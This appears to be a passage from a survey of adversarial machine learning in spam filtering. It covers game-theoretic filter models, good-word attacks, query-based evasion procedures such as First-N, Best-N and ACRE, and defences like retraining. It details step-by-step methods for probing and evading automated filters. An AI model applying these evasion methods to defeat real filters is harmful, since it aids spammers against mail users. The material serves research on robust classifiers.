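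The general problem is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items that a bag can carry. In the example, adding all four words would lower the log odds by 5.1, which is 2.1 more than necessary. The spammer can therefore save letters by leaving out words whose effects total no more than 2.1, and he wants to save as many as possible. Leaving out A saves twelve letters, while the best alternative, leaving out B and D, saves eight. Dalvi and colleagues note that the knapsack problem reduces to the spammer's problem, which is therefore NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case efficiently.

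They get around this by rounding the log odds to whole units and using dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems. In tenths, the gap in the example is 30 and the four words contribute 20, 12, 10 and 9. Let F(i, w) be the lowest cost of reducing the log odds by at least w using only the first i words. The spammer either skips word i or adds it, so

F(i, w) = the smaller of F(i−1, w) and F(i−1, w − gain_i) + cost_i

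The cost is zero once w is zero or less, and infinite if words run out before that. Counting cost in letters, the last step compares two options:

- Skip D and reach 30 with A, B and C. The cheapest way is A and C, at 15 letters.
- Add D for 4 letters and reach the remaining 21 with A, B and C. The cheapest way is B and C, at 7 letters, which makes 11 in all.

The program stores each F(i, w) so that it never computes the same one twice. The running time is proportional to the gap, measured in rounded units, times the total number of possible feature values. Finer rounding gives a more precise answer but takes longer.

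Dalvi and colleagues also give a shortcut for ruling out a disguise. If the most efficient change lowers the log odds by less than gap/ΔU_A per unit of cost, no disguise is worth its cost. In the example, the most efficient word is C, at 1.0/0.3, or about 3.3. If success is worth 0.8, the spammer needs 3.0/0.8, or 3.75, so he can give up without the full calculation. If success is worth 1.0, he needs only 3.0, so he has to run the full calculation to find that the minimum cost of a disguise is 1.1, more than success is worth.

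### A filter built for disguised spam

The owner can run the same calculation. Of the probabilities that the filter uses, the spammer changes only one, the probability of seeing a given message among spam. The adversary-aware filter replaces it with

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), over every x that the spammer would send as x′

For a given message, the filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages whose best disguise would be this message. It also includes the probability of the message itself if the spammer would have had no reason to change it, or if every change would have cost more than it gained.

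In the example where each added word costs 1, suppose that spam and legitimate mail are equally common, and that a plain sales pitch makes up 220 of every million spams and 2 of every million legitimate messages. Its odds of being spam are 110 to 1, which is above the threshold of 5.5 to 1 by about 3.0 on the natural log scale. Suppose also that the same pitch with words A and B added makes up 9 of every million spams and 2 of every million legitimate messages. Its odds are 4.5 to 1, so the ordinary filter lets it through. If the spammer adds A and B to every copy of the plain pitch, the padded version makes up 229 of every million spams, and the aware filter blocks it because its odds are now more than 100 to 1.

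The count for the plain pitch falls from 220 to zero because a spammer who behaves as predicted never sends it undisguised. The aware filter therefore lets the plain pitch through. This helps the 2 legitimate senders per million whose messages look like spam, but it also lets through spammers who don't disguise the pitch. Dalvi and colleagues report no results for the aware filter on undisguised spam.

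Checking every possible original message would take far too long. The paper proves that if x′ is the lowest-cost disguise of x, it is also the lowest-cost disguise of any message with only some of the changes from x to x′. The proof assumes that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it through an intermediate value. The program can therefore start from single changes and rule out most combinations. The result also gives a lower bound on the sum over possible originals, using only those that differ from x′ in one feature. In the experiments, this bound was good enough to classify messages.

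### Results on two mail collections

Dalvi and colleagues tested the filters on Ling-Spam, the collection of 481 spams and 2,412 legitimate messages that Androutsopoulos and his co-workers had used, and on a smaller collection of 1,431 emails, of which 789 were spam. Their simulated spammer gained 20 from each spam that got through. He had three ways to disguise a message:

- adding words at a cost of 1 each, which allowed about 20 words
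- adding words at 0.1 per character, which allowed about 200 characters
- replacing words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, at a cost of 1 each

With a penalty of 10 for blocking a legitimate message, the Ling-Spam results were:

| Spammer's method | Spam missed by ordinary filter | Spam missed by aware filter | Legitimate mail blocked by ordinary filter | Legitimate mail blocked by aware filter |
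|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 94 | not reported | 2 | not reported |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 | 2 | 0 |
| Adding words, paying by length | 477 | 94 | 2 | 0 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 | 2 | 1 |

Adding words got every spam past the ordinary filter. The aware filter did about as well against this attack as the ordinary filter did with no attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. These counts give the owner an average payoff per message of 0.93 with the ordinary filter before the attack, 0.66 with the ordinary filter under attack, and 0.94 with the aware filter under attack.

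The difference is larger when the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000. A single such error then lowers the ordinary filter's average payoff to 0.54 even without an attack, while the aware filter averages 0.89 under attack. Dalvi and colleagues explain that the spammer is unlikely to send spam unaltered, so the aware filter can pass legitimate messages that look like unaltered spam.

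Synonyms were the least effective disguise against the ordinary filter, which still caught 73 spams. Most words have few synonyms, which limits what the spammer can do. Against the aware filter, however, synonyms were the most effective disguise and got 70 more spams through than adding words by length did. The paper does not explain why.

The results show that the owner can undo a disguise if he knows exactly how the spammer chose it. They are weaker evidence about real spam, because the same model generated the attacks and the defence, and nobody measured the costs or the value of 20. The spammer also chose his disguises to beat the ordinary filter even when the aware filter was classifying his mail, which Li and Vorobeychik (2018) describe in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* as playing out only the first two steps of the game.

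### Repeated play and equilibrium

Dalvi and colleagues also extended the game over repeated rounds. In each round, the spammer trained a naive Bayes model on the current filter's classifications and disguised his messages to evade that model. The owner then built a new aware filter to counter these disguises. The spammer's model performed about as well as the filter it imitated, which Dalvi and colleagues took as support for the simplification.

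On Ling-Spam, with a spammer who could only add words, the game never reached an equilibrium, and the owner's payoff alternated between two values. The spammer added the most innocent-looking words, the next model learned that these words were common in spam, and he switched to others. Once the original words no longer appeared in spam, they looked innocent again, so he went back to them. The aware filter still beat plain naive Bayes in every round.

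A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. Dalvi and colleagues state a theorem that an equilibrium always exists when the spammer can either turn x into x′ at a cost of 1 or cannot do it at all. A program can find this equilibrium in time polynomial in the number of possible messages. They omitted the proof for lack of space. The theorem does not cover the repeated experiment, where adding three words cost three times as much as adding one.

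The equilibrium is also hard to compute, because the number of possible messages doubles with each word added to the vocabulary. Five words give 32 possible messages and more than four billion ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail. The computation requires the exact probability of every message, which neither player knows. An equilibrium strategy also assumes an opponent who plays optimally, which the paper calls "highly unrealistic" here. The paper therefore analyses one move by each side.

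Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton, in *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, looked directly for the end state. Their spammer moves first, choosing how to transform his messages, and the filter owner responds with the best classifier. Each spam that gets through earns a fixed profit minus an amount proportional to how far the spammer has changed it. They simulated this game on artificial data with six numerical features. When both types of error counted equally, the spammer earned 0.19 per message without changing his messages. He could raise this to 0.50 if changes were free, but only to 0.20 if they carried a modest cost.

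If this holds for real mail, a filter's owner should look for features that are expensive to change and worry less about predicting each new disguise. Kantarcioglu and colleagues gave the sender's IP address as an example, along with blocking the network port that home computers use to send mail directly. A spammer can add an innocent word for almost nothing, but finding another computer to send from costs him more.

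### Where the assumptions fail

Dalvi and colleagues acknowledged that the players would probably not know each other's parameters in practice, but thought each could make a rough guess. In *Adversarial Learning* (2005), Lowd and Meek called the assumption that the attacker knows the classifier perfectly "unrealistic" and studied how he could learn enough about it by sending it test messages.

A spammer can at least test his messages against a filter, but the filter's owner has no similar way to find out how much the spammer loses by changing a word. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2011) tried to estimate this loss from real mail in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*. A single parameter in their model sets how much the spammer loses by changing a message. They trained filters on samples of the oldest 2,000 messages in a collection, tried different values of the parameter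 on samples of the next 2,000, and tested on everything later. The parameter made almost no difference on the second batch, so that batch gave them little guidance, although they chose the values that generally worked best there. It made much more difference on later mail, which an owner would not yet have. They concluded that the parameter is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the future or outside knowledge about the spammer.

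Their cost function was also simpler than the one from 2004. It used the squared distance between the original and altered messages, so it had no separate term for damage to the sales pitch.

The aware filter also depends on clean training data. If a spammer has influenced the training mail, the word scores are wrong, and so are the disguises that the owner infers from them. Even without deliberate poisoning, the training spam may already be disguised, whereas the model treats it as the spammer's preferred text before any disguise. Hulten's Hotmail samples showed that spammers were already using disguises in 2003, so an owner who trained on such mail would be calculating how spammers would disguise messages they had already disguised.

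Playing a Nash equilibrium also relies on the spammer playing as predicted. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, warned that if the owner plays a Nash equilibrium and the spammer departs from it, both may do arbitrarily badly. They suspected that real spammers follow rules of thumb based on past experience and experiments with the filter. They proposed a Stackelberg game instead, in which the owner commits to a filter and the spammer can see it before choosing his changes. This removes the need for a unique equilibrium, but it still requires the spammer to minimise a cost that the owner has specified correctly.

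Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer measured what an owner loses by preparing for an attack that never comes. They compared ordinary logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with a version trained for the equilibrium of their game. The scores below are F-measures, which combine the share of blocked mail that is spam with the share of spam that the filter blocks:

| Mail collection | Spammer's behaviour | Ordinary filter | Equilibrium filter |
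|---|---|---|---|
| Email provider | No change | 0.957 | 0.924 |
| Email provider | Equilibrium attack | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Mailing lists | No change | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| Mailing lists | Equilibrium attack | 0.958 | 0.976 |

On the provider's mail, the equilibrium filter loses 0.033 if there is no attack and gains 0.013 if there is one, so it is worth using only if the owner thinks an attack is more than about 70% likely. On the mailing lists, the threshold is about 15%.

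The best evidence that planning for an adversary helps comes from tests on real mail in chronological order. Brückner and his co-authors trained filters on old messages from four collections, which together covered 1999 to 2010, and tested them on later ones. The equilibrium version of logistic regression did significantly better than the ordinary version in 59 comparisons and significantly worse in 5. The two versions differed little on a collection that covered only a few months, presumably because the mail had hardly changed. These tests don't show that spammers played the equilibrium, or even that they were reacting to filters, because a filter trained to withstand changes in spam may also do better when spam changes for other reasons.

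### Treating the spammer's choice as uncertain

Adversarial risk analysis drops the assumption that the players know each other's payoffs. It advises one side only, and treats the opponent's decision as a random variable. Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*, applied it to the 2004 model. The owner describes what he believes about the spammer's gains, costs and expectations as probability distributions. A program draws values from these distributions many times, finds the spammer's best attack for each draw, and counts how often each attack comes out on top. The filter then uses these frequencies in place of the certainties in the earlier sum:

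P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(spammer turns x into x′) · P(x | +)

In the sales pitch example, suppose the draws give a 60% chance that the spammer adds A and B, a 30% chance that he adds A and C, and a 10% chance that he leaves the pitch alone. The version with A and B now accounts for 132 + 9 = 141 spams per million, against 2 legitimate messages, so the filter still blocks it. The plain pitch accounts for 22 spams per million, giving odds of 11 to 1, so the 10% chance that the spammer does nothing is enough for the filter to block that version too and close the loophole in the original rule.

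Naveiro and colleagues tested this on 4,601 emails described by 54 words, with a spammer who could add one word. When the spammer behaved as the owner expected, the new filter and the game-theoretic one performed similarly if the owner was fairly confident, but the new filter did worse if he overstated his uncertainty. When the spammer's beliefs about the filter differed substantially from what the owner had assumed, the new filter was more accurate, even when the owner's errors followed a different kind of distribution from the one built into the filter.

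They also tried attacks that added at most two words. On Ling-Spam, ordinary naive Bayes missed all the spam, while the new filter missed 5.7% and blocked 3.9% of legitimate mail. On Enron-Spam, a collection of company email, the new filter missed 30.5% of the spam and blocked 13.2% of legitimate mail. Naive Bayes blocked 28.3% of legitimate mail there, but few owners would accept even 13.2%.

The tests allowed only a few added words because of the computing time required. The number of possible originals grows roughly as nᵏ for a vocabulary of n words and k additions, and the program has to simulate each original separately. Sampling half of the originals reduced accuracy only slightly, and a 16-core processor made the program almost five times faster, but the tests still allowed far fewer than the 20 words that the spammer could add in 2004.

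The method also leads to an infinite regress, because the spammer's choice depends on what he believes about the filter, which depends on what he thinks the owner believes about him, and so on. Naveiro and colleagues suggest stopping when the owner has no more information and using a deliberately vague distribution for the rest. The owner therefore no longer needs to know the spammer's exact costs, but still needs a reasonable idea of their range.

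Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues later made the approach more practical in *Protecting Classifiers From Attacks* (2020) by moving the simulated attacks into training, so that the filter no longer has to run them for each incoming message. Their version works with differentiable classifiers, such as neural networks. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), however, still assumes common knowledge. It analyses a game of complete information in which the only uncertainty is whether an attacker is present.

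Li and Vorobeychik kept the spammer's trade-off but separated it from the filter's design. Their program trains a filter, computes the best evasion for each malicious example, adds these evasions to the training set, and repeats until no new ones appear. It works with almost any classifier and any model of the attacker, including one who gives up when the lowest-cost evasion exceeds his budget. They also changed the cost of using synonyms, because a measure that counts altered words treats a synonym like any other alteration, even if the message keeps its meaning. The filter's owner still has to decide which words are interchangeable and how large the spammer's budget is.

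## Good-word attacks and the queries they need

The spammer in the 2004 model could read every word score in the filter, but a real spammer has to guess the scores or work them out by sending test messages. Starting that year, several researchers measured how well guessing and testing worked. Most of them studied the good-word attack, in which a spammer pads his message with words that are common in legitimate mail and rare in spam. Barreno and colleagues classify this as an exploratory integrity attack in their taxonomy.

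Graham wrote in 2003 that spammers could get past a Bayesian filter only by adding good words or using fewer bad ones. Adding good words leaves the sales pitch intact, and it works because the filter adds up word scores, so enough good words outweigh the bad ones. In the mailing-list discussion *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed this weakness to the filters being naive, since they count a good word no matter where it appears.

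### Using one filter to beat another

At the 2004 MIT Spam Conference, Graham-Cumming presented two attacks he had just tried on POPFile, his own mail sorter. He later summarised them in Virus Bulletin. In the first attack, he added random words to a short spam message without any feedback. Only 0.04% of the altered messages got through.

The second attack used feedback. Each message contained a web bug, an image stored on the sender's server. When the recipient's mail program displayed the message, it fetched the image, and the sender learned that the message had got past the filter. Graham-Cumming then trained a second Bayesian filter on the random words in that message. After sending 10,000 messages to a single user, he had a small set of words that could get a spam message through.

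The words were peculiar to that user, so a spammer would have to start again for each new target. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", from which Peters (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, guessed that Graham-Cumming had once attended a conference in Berkshire and stayed at the Marriott. Graham-Cumming himself called the attack impractical, and a mail program that doesn't load remote images defeats it. Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, thought it might still be worth the effort against a large group of people sharing one filter.

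One participant in the discussion suggested that spammers could find personal words more easily by taking them from the target's public web pages and posts, which their address-harvesting programs visit anyway. Graham-Cumming had also tested this and found that about 40% of the uncommon words near his own email address were purely good words for his filter. The method was less effective than probing, but he considered it practical.

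Peters had occasionally seen spammers use a simpler disguise, sending the spam as a reply to a message the target had posted on a public mailing list and quoting the whole original. Such a reply will almost certainly pass the filter, and people open replies to their own messages. But they are then more likely to be angry with the sender than to buy anything. Sending these replies also costs more than sending one message to millions of addresses, so a spammer can lose money even if every reply passes the filter.

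### Guessing good words

Without feedback, a spammer has to guess which words a filter treats as good. In 2004, Wittel and Wu tested two kinds of guess, words from a dictionary and words from a list of common English words with the spammy ones removed. They added between 10 and 400 words of one kind to a very short spam advertising a spyware remover, making 1,000 versions at each length. They tested these on two open-source filters, SpamBayes and CRM114, which they had trained on 3,000 spams and 3,000 legitimate messages.

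CRM114 caught every version. Adding common words even tended to raise its spam scores. SpamBayes, which can also label a message "unsure", did much worse:

| Words added | Dictionary words: spam / unsure / legitimate | Common words: spam / unsure / legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 937 / 63 / 0 | 772 / 228 / 0 |
| 50 | 484 / 516 / 0 | 16 / 984 / 0 |
| 100 | 22 / 978 / 0 | 0 / 57 / 943 |
| 200 | 0 / 731 / 269 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |
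| 400 | 0 / 142 / 858 | 0 / 0 / 1,000 |

Whether 50 common words are enough therefore depends on what the recipient does with mail the filter marks as unsure. The success of dictionary words contradicted Graham-Cumming's result, and Wittel and Wu suggested that differences in training data or scoring might explain the discrepancy. A more basic weakness of the experiment is that every test message was a version of the same spam. According to Virus Bulletin, critics also objected that the messages had very little header information, which most Bayesian filters use heavily.

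Lowd and Meek's *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* uses much more data. They trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that users had labelled, all from before May 2004, and tested them on 10,000 messages that other users received in the first week of May. One was a naive Bayes filter and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which here amounts to logistic regression. Both add up word weights, but naive Bayes derives each weight from separate word counts, while maximum entropy training chooses the weights that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters used almost 290,000 features, including words and details from message headers.

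Lowd and Meek set both filters to block 10% of legitimate mail, a very high rate, though they attributed part of it to users mislabelling messages. They briefly tried 5% and found the filters easier to attack, as one would expect, since a lower rate requires stronger evidence before blocking. They scaled the weights so that the median blocked spam was exactly 1 over the threshold. On this scale, a word with a weight of −0.01 provides 1% of the reduction the median spam needs, and any list of words whose weights add up to −1 gets half of the blocked spam through.

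Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because their average weight was positive. By 2004 most email was spam and a lot of spam already contained random words, so ordinary dictionary words had become mild evidence of spam.

Lowd and Meek also tried the most frequent words in four collections of English. Finally they ranked words by how much more often they occurred in those collections than in a public archive of recent spam. This ratio is close to the calculation that a naive Bayes filter performs in training, so the spammer is in effect building a rough copy of the filter out of public data. These are the numbers of words needed to get half of the blocked spam through:

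| Collection | Frequent words, naive Bayes | Frequent words, maximum entropy | Highest-ratio words, naive Bayes | Highest-ratio words, maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters news | 1,350 | 1,420 | 112 | 735 |
| Written English | 1,920 | 2,110 | 133 | 305 |
| Spoken English | 1,470 | 1,040 | 159 | 256 |
| Usenet, 1992 | 898 | 845 | 257 | 149 |

Adding 112 or 149 words to a short advertisement lengthens it by only a paragraph or two, whereas adding 1,000 would be conspicuous. The spammer needs to know which kind of filter he faces, because the word list that works best against naive Bayes works worst against maximum entropy. If he doesn't know, his safest choice is a list drawn from spoken English, which takes at most 256 words against either filter.

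### Testing words on the filter

A spammer with an account behind the filter can do better by sending test messages to himself. Graham-Cumming's method tried random groups of words, but most of the messages were blocked, and a blocked message revealed little. Lowd and Meek improved on this by starting from a message so close to the filter's threshold that a single word changes whether it is blocked.

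The simpler procedure, First-N, begins with a spam message that the filter blocks and a legitimate message that it passes. The spammer edits the legitimate message one word at a time, first removing words that the spam does not contain and then adding words from the spam, until the filter blocks the result. The last two versions differ by one word, and both are probably near the threshold. He then tests dictionary words one at a time by adding each to the last version, which the filter blocks. If the message passes, the word is good. He stops when he has N good words.

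First-N finds good words but doesn't rank them. A second procedure, Best-N, also collects bad words, by adding dictionary words to the barely passing message and noting which ones get it blocked. The spammer then adds a bad word and a good word together to the barely blocked message, and if it passes, the good word outweighs the bad one. Testing a bad word against each remaining good word splits them into a stronger and a weaker group. If the stronger group has more than N words, he discards the weaker group. Otherwise he keeps all the stronger words and looks for the rest among the weaker ones.

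For the same target of half the blocked spam, Lowd and Meek compared these attacks with the best guesses from the previous table:

| Attack | Naive Bayes: words | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best guess | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First-N | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best-N | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

Before the attack, the maximum entropy filter let through 31% less spam than naive Bayes, but a spammer who could test words needed only about a third as many words to get past it. The filter gave some words very large weights. The best single word against it had a weight of −0.63, which was 63% of what the median spam needed to get through, while the best word against naive Bayes had a weight of −0.13. An attacker could use these large weights only if he could find the words that had them, which explains why the maximum entropy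 filter was slightly harder than naive Bayes to beat by guessing.

The choice between First-N and Best-N depends on the size of the campaign. Against the maximum entropy filter, Best-N adds 11 fewer words per message than First-N but needs about 65,000 more queries. Lowd and Meek considered 100,000 queries reasonable if the resulting word list would get 10 million emails past a filter, whereas even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects only 1,000 accounts. This supports Graham's case for personal filters. A spammer has to make the queries only once per filter, so he gains much more from attacking a large provider's shared filter than from attacking one person's.

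### The cheapest message that passes

A spammer can use a word list for a whole campaign, but the list doesn't show him the smallest change that would get a particular message past the filter. *Adversarial Learning*, the same pair's other 2005 paper, generalized the problem of finding that change as adversarial classifier reverse engineering (ACRE).

The attacker has one input that the classifier blocks and one that it passes. He can submit any input he likes and learn whether it passes, which computer scientists call a membership query. He also has an adversarial cost function, a(x), which gives the cost of using input x instead of the one he would ideally send. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest cost among all the inputs that pass:

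MAC = min a(x), over every x that the classifier passes

Lowd and Meek called a class of classifiers ACRE learnable if some procedure always finds an input with this minimal cost using polynomially many queries, meaning that the number of queries grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Size is measured by the number of features and the length of a full description of the classifier and the two starting inputs. Trying every combination of n words would take 2ⁿ queries, which is not polynomial. If the procedure guarantees only an input that costs at most k times the minimum, the class is ACRE k-learnable.

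The attacker in this problem wants the lowest-cost disguise for his message, even if it costs more than he would earn from delivery. The attacker in Dalvi and colleagues' game weighs that cost against the profit, and he has to know the classifier. Here the attacker needs to learn only enough about the classifier to disguise his own message.

How hard the problem is depends on the cost function as well as the classifier. If every input costs the same, the attacker can use the passing input he already has and make no queries at all. At the other extreme, suppose a classifier passes just two of all possible inputs, and the attacker has been given the more expensive one. He can find the other only by a lucky guess or by searching through an exponential number of possibilities. Lowd and Meek therefore concentrated on linear classifiers, which include naive Bayes, and on linear costs:

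a(x) = Σ aᵢ · |xᵢ − xᵢᵃ|

Here xᵃ is the ideal spam, the one with the best sales pitch, and aᵢ is the cost of changing feature i by one unit. A spammer would assign a higher cost to removing the product's name than to removing most other words.

### Features that can take any value

When features are continuous, the attacker can learn the relative weight of every feature. He proceeds as follows:

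1. He starts with the blocked input and changes its features one at a time to match the passing input. At some point the verdict changes, so the feature he changed last must have a non-zero weight. This takes at most n queries for n features.
2. He adjusts that feature by binary search, halving the interval each time, until he has an input almost exactly on the boundary. He then moves the feature by one unit, which gives him an input at a known distance from the boundary.
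3. For every other feature, he measures how far he has to change it before the verdict flips. If half a unit of a feature has the same effect as one unit of the first, its weight is twice as large.
4. He picks the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost and changes only that feature in his ideal input, again using binary search to find the smallest change that works.

Changing one feature is enough because both the score and the cost are sums over features. Suppose the attacker has to lower the score by 6. Feature A lowers it by 2 per unit and costs 1 per unit, while feature B lowers it by 3 and costs 2. Using A alone takes three units and costs 3, and using B alone takes two units and costs 4. Any mixture costs something in between, so A alone is the best choice. The attacker knows the weights only approximately, but Lowd and Meek proved that he can get within a factor of 1 + ε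 of the minimum cost, for any ε he chooses. The number of steps in each search grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so greater precision takes few extra steps.

### Words that are either present or absent

A spam filter's features are usually Boolean, meaning that a word is either in the message or not, so a spammer can't add 40 units of his best word or measure a word's weight by gradually increasing its value. Lowd and Meek showed that working out whether a given word can ever affect the verdict is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight matters only if some combination of other words brings the score almost exactly to the threshold. Finding that combination is as hard as the subset-sum problem of choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total.

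The spammer can still find a good disguise without knowing all the weights, at least if every changed word costs the same. He treats the legitimate message he started with as a heavily disguised version of his ideal spam, with some words missing and many added. Then he repeats two steps for as long as either one works:

- He undoes any single change that he can undo without getting the message blocked.
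- He replaces any two changes with one new change, if the message still passes.

Suppose a spammer's ideal spam has to lose 6 points, and the current version has five changes worth 2.5, 1.5, 1.2, 1.1 and 0.8. He can undo the last one, since the other four are worth 6.3, but he cannot then undo any of those four. He next replaces the changes worth 1.2 and 1.1 with a single word worth 3.0, and those worth 2.5 and 1.5 with another word worth 3.2. He now has two changes worth 6.2 in total, and he found them using the filter's verdicts without seeing the points.

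When neither step works, the disguise has at most twice as many changes as the best one. Suppose the best disguise has m changes and the current one has more than 2m. If the message has to lose g points, at least one of the m changes must be worth g/m or more. Every change in the current disguise is needed, so removing any one of them brings the total below g. At least 2m changes remain, which form m pairs worth less than g altogether, so at least one pair is worth less than g/m. The spammer could replace that pair with the change worth at least g/m from the best disguise, so the procedure would not have stopped. The complete proof also covers changes that the two disguises share.

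Lowd and Meek tried this on their Hotmail filters, with 1,000 runs for each combination of filter and word list. They skipped tests that could not help, which reduced the number of queries without affecting the guarantee:

| Filter | Words the spammer tried | Median changes | Median cost relative to the best | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 23,000 from a dictionary | 23 | 1.136 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
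| Naive Bayes | 1,000 common | 34 | 1.105 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| Naive Bayes | 1,000 random | 31 | 1.120 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 23,000 from a dictionary | 10 | 1.167 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 common | 12 | 1.108 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| Maximum entropy | 1,000 random | 12 | 1.158 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

The worst disguise in any run needed 50% more word changes than the best possible one, well within the guaranteed limit of 100% more. These figures exclude runs that failed at the start because the spammer found no word that changed the verdict, which happened in 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and 27.6% against maximum entropy. The spammer could change only words in the message body, and sometimes other features decided the verdict. Lowd and Meek expected that starting from a different pair of messages could get around this.

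A quarter of a million queries is a lot for one message. A spammer who tried only 1,000 random words needed less than a tenth as many queries but made eight more changes, so he needs to know almost none of the filter's vocabulary.

### Evasion without reconstructing the boundary

The procedure for continuous features estimates all the classifier's weights and so reconstructs its decision boundary, the surface that separates blocked inputs from passing ones. This takes a feasible number of queries if the boundary is flat, but may not if it is curved. It was unclear whether this difficulty would protect more complicated classifiers.

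Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, showed that an attacker can often evade a classifier without reconstructing its decision boundary. They studied classifiers for which either the blocked inputs or the passing inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. These include all linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that accept everything inside a sphere around normal behaviour. The number of queries needed to reconstruct a general convex boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find one passing input close to what the attacker wants to send need not.

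Suppose the blocked set is convex and the cost is linear, as in the ACRE formula. The inputs that cost at most some amount C form a diamond-like shape around the attacker's ideal input. With D features, this shape has only 2D corners, each reached by raising or lowering a single feature. The attacker queries the corners. If the classifier blocks all of them, it also blocks everything between them, because the blocked set is convex, so no disguise costing C or less can work. If one corner passes, the attacker has a disguise that costs C. Either result narrows the range of possible minimum costs, and the attacker tries again with a new C.

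With 50 features, a minimum cost known to lie between 1 and 100, and a tolerance of 10%, this takes six rounds of at most 100 queries each. The attacker finds a nearly optimal disguise in at most 600 queries, while still knowing very little about most of the boundary. Nelson and colleagues also gave a refined version that takes fewer queries when the search has many rounds, and it needs fewer than the 2005 method even on linear classifiers.

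When the passing set is convex instead, the disguise that changes the message least need not be at a corner. Nelson and colleagues used a random search that takes roughly D⁵ queries, ignoring logarithmic terms. This is polynomial, but for 50 features it comes to more than 300 million queries before any constant factors, so "efficient" here has little to do with how many queries a spammer could make.

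The number of queries also depends heavily on how cost is measured. If the attacker uses straight-line distance, the inputs within a given cost form a ball, which has no corners to check. Nelson and colleagues proved that every procedure then needs exponentially many queries in the worst case over all convex blocked sets. For the same 50 features and 10% tolerance, their formula gives a minimum of nearly 2 × 10¹⁸ queries. Against a linear classifier, the attacker can still avoid this worst case by learning the weights first and calculating the nearest passing input from them.

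These procedures assume that the attacker knows the features and can query any combination of feature values. A real spammer has to write an email that produces those values, and the feedback he gets may be unreliable. His queries also cluster around the message he wants to send, which makes his intentions easy to guess. Nelson and colleagues accepted these limits because they wanted to know how vulnerable a filter is, and they thought their algorithms were more useful to analysts than to spammers. An attacker who has a copy of the classifier can avoid queries and follow the slope of its score, as Biggio and colleagues did in 2013.

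### Defences and their measured effect

One defence is to give spammers no feedback. Virus Bulletin recommended blocking web bugs, delivery-failure notices and error messages from the mail server. Blocking these would have stopped Graham-Cumming's second attack, but a spammer can still open an account with a public mail service and see what arrives, or guess words without any feedback.

The owner could also make the filter's answers unreliable, but Lowd and Meek doubted that this would help much. If the filter errs at a fixed rate, the spammer can repeat each test and average the results. If it errs more often near the threshold, he can infer from the mistakes that he is close. In either case, the owner is deliberately making the filter misclassify real mail. According to *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017), later work on randomised classifiers found that the defender's best policy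 tends to be either to randomise uniformly, ignoring accuracy, or not to randomise at all.

Detecting lists of unrelated words is no more promising as a defense, since spammers can search the web for ordinary paragraphs that contain many of the words they want.

Lowd and Meek made the maximum entropy filter somewhat harder to attack by retraining it with a stronger penalty on large weights, which spread weight more evenly across words. Each attack then needed 60% to 100% more words and at most three times as many queries. The filter was still easier to beat than naive Bayes. An even stronger penalty might have improved it further, while reducing the amount of spam it caught when nobody was attacking.

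The only defence that Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. They split their 10,000 test messages in half and padded the spam in one half with random words from a list of 1,000 good ones, stopping as soon as each message passed. Then they added that half to the training data, with extra copies so that it would count for more, and tested the filter on the other half. The table gives the reduction in blocked spam, compared with the original filter under no attack:

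| Filter | First-N, before retraining | First-N, after | Best-N, before retraining | Best-N, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | 62.52% | −0.02% | 87.22% | −1.38% |
| Maximum entropy | 99.76% | −0.30% | 99.94% | 0.15% |

A negative figure means that the retrained filter blocked more spam than the original had. Retraining removed almost all of the padding's advantage without reducing the amount of unpadded spam the filters caught. The result is slightly optimistic, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of extra copies that worked best on the test data. It also covers only one round of padding and retraining. They assumed, "and hope!", that owners can retrain faster than spammers can find new words.

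For retraining to counter good-word attacks, the training data has to include padded spam. Wittel and Wu tried training SpamBayes on their spam without the padding, and 735 of the 1,000 versions padded with 100 common words still passed, down from 943. Such training updates the scores of words in the sales pitch but not those of the good words. *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge, 2008) summarises a larger experiment that Webb and others reported in 2005, using around a million messages. Four filters with accuracies of up to 98% fell to between 50% and 75% on spam mixed with pieces of legitimate mail. Accuracy on the mixed messages improved when half of the training messages were of this kind.

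Jorgensen and colleagues built a filter that divides each email into parts and blocks it if any part looks like spam, so good words in one part can't offset a sales pitch in another. The simplest version splits the message in half, on the assumption that spammers put the good words at the beginning or end to keep the pitch readable. A spammer who knows this can spread the good words throughout the message, so the researchers also tried grouping words by how spammy they were, regardless of position. They found that the method withstood good-word attacks better than the ordinary version of the same classifier.

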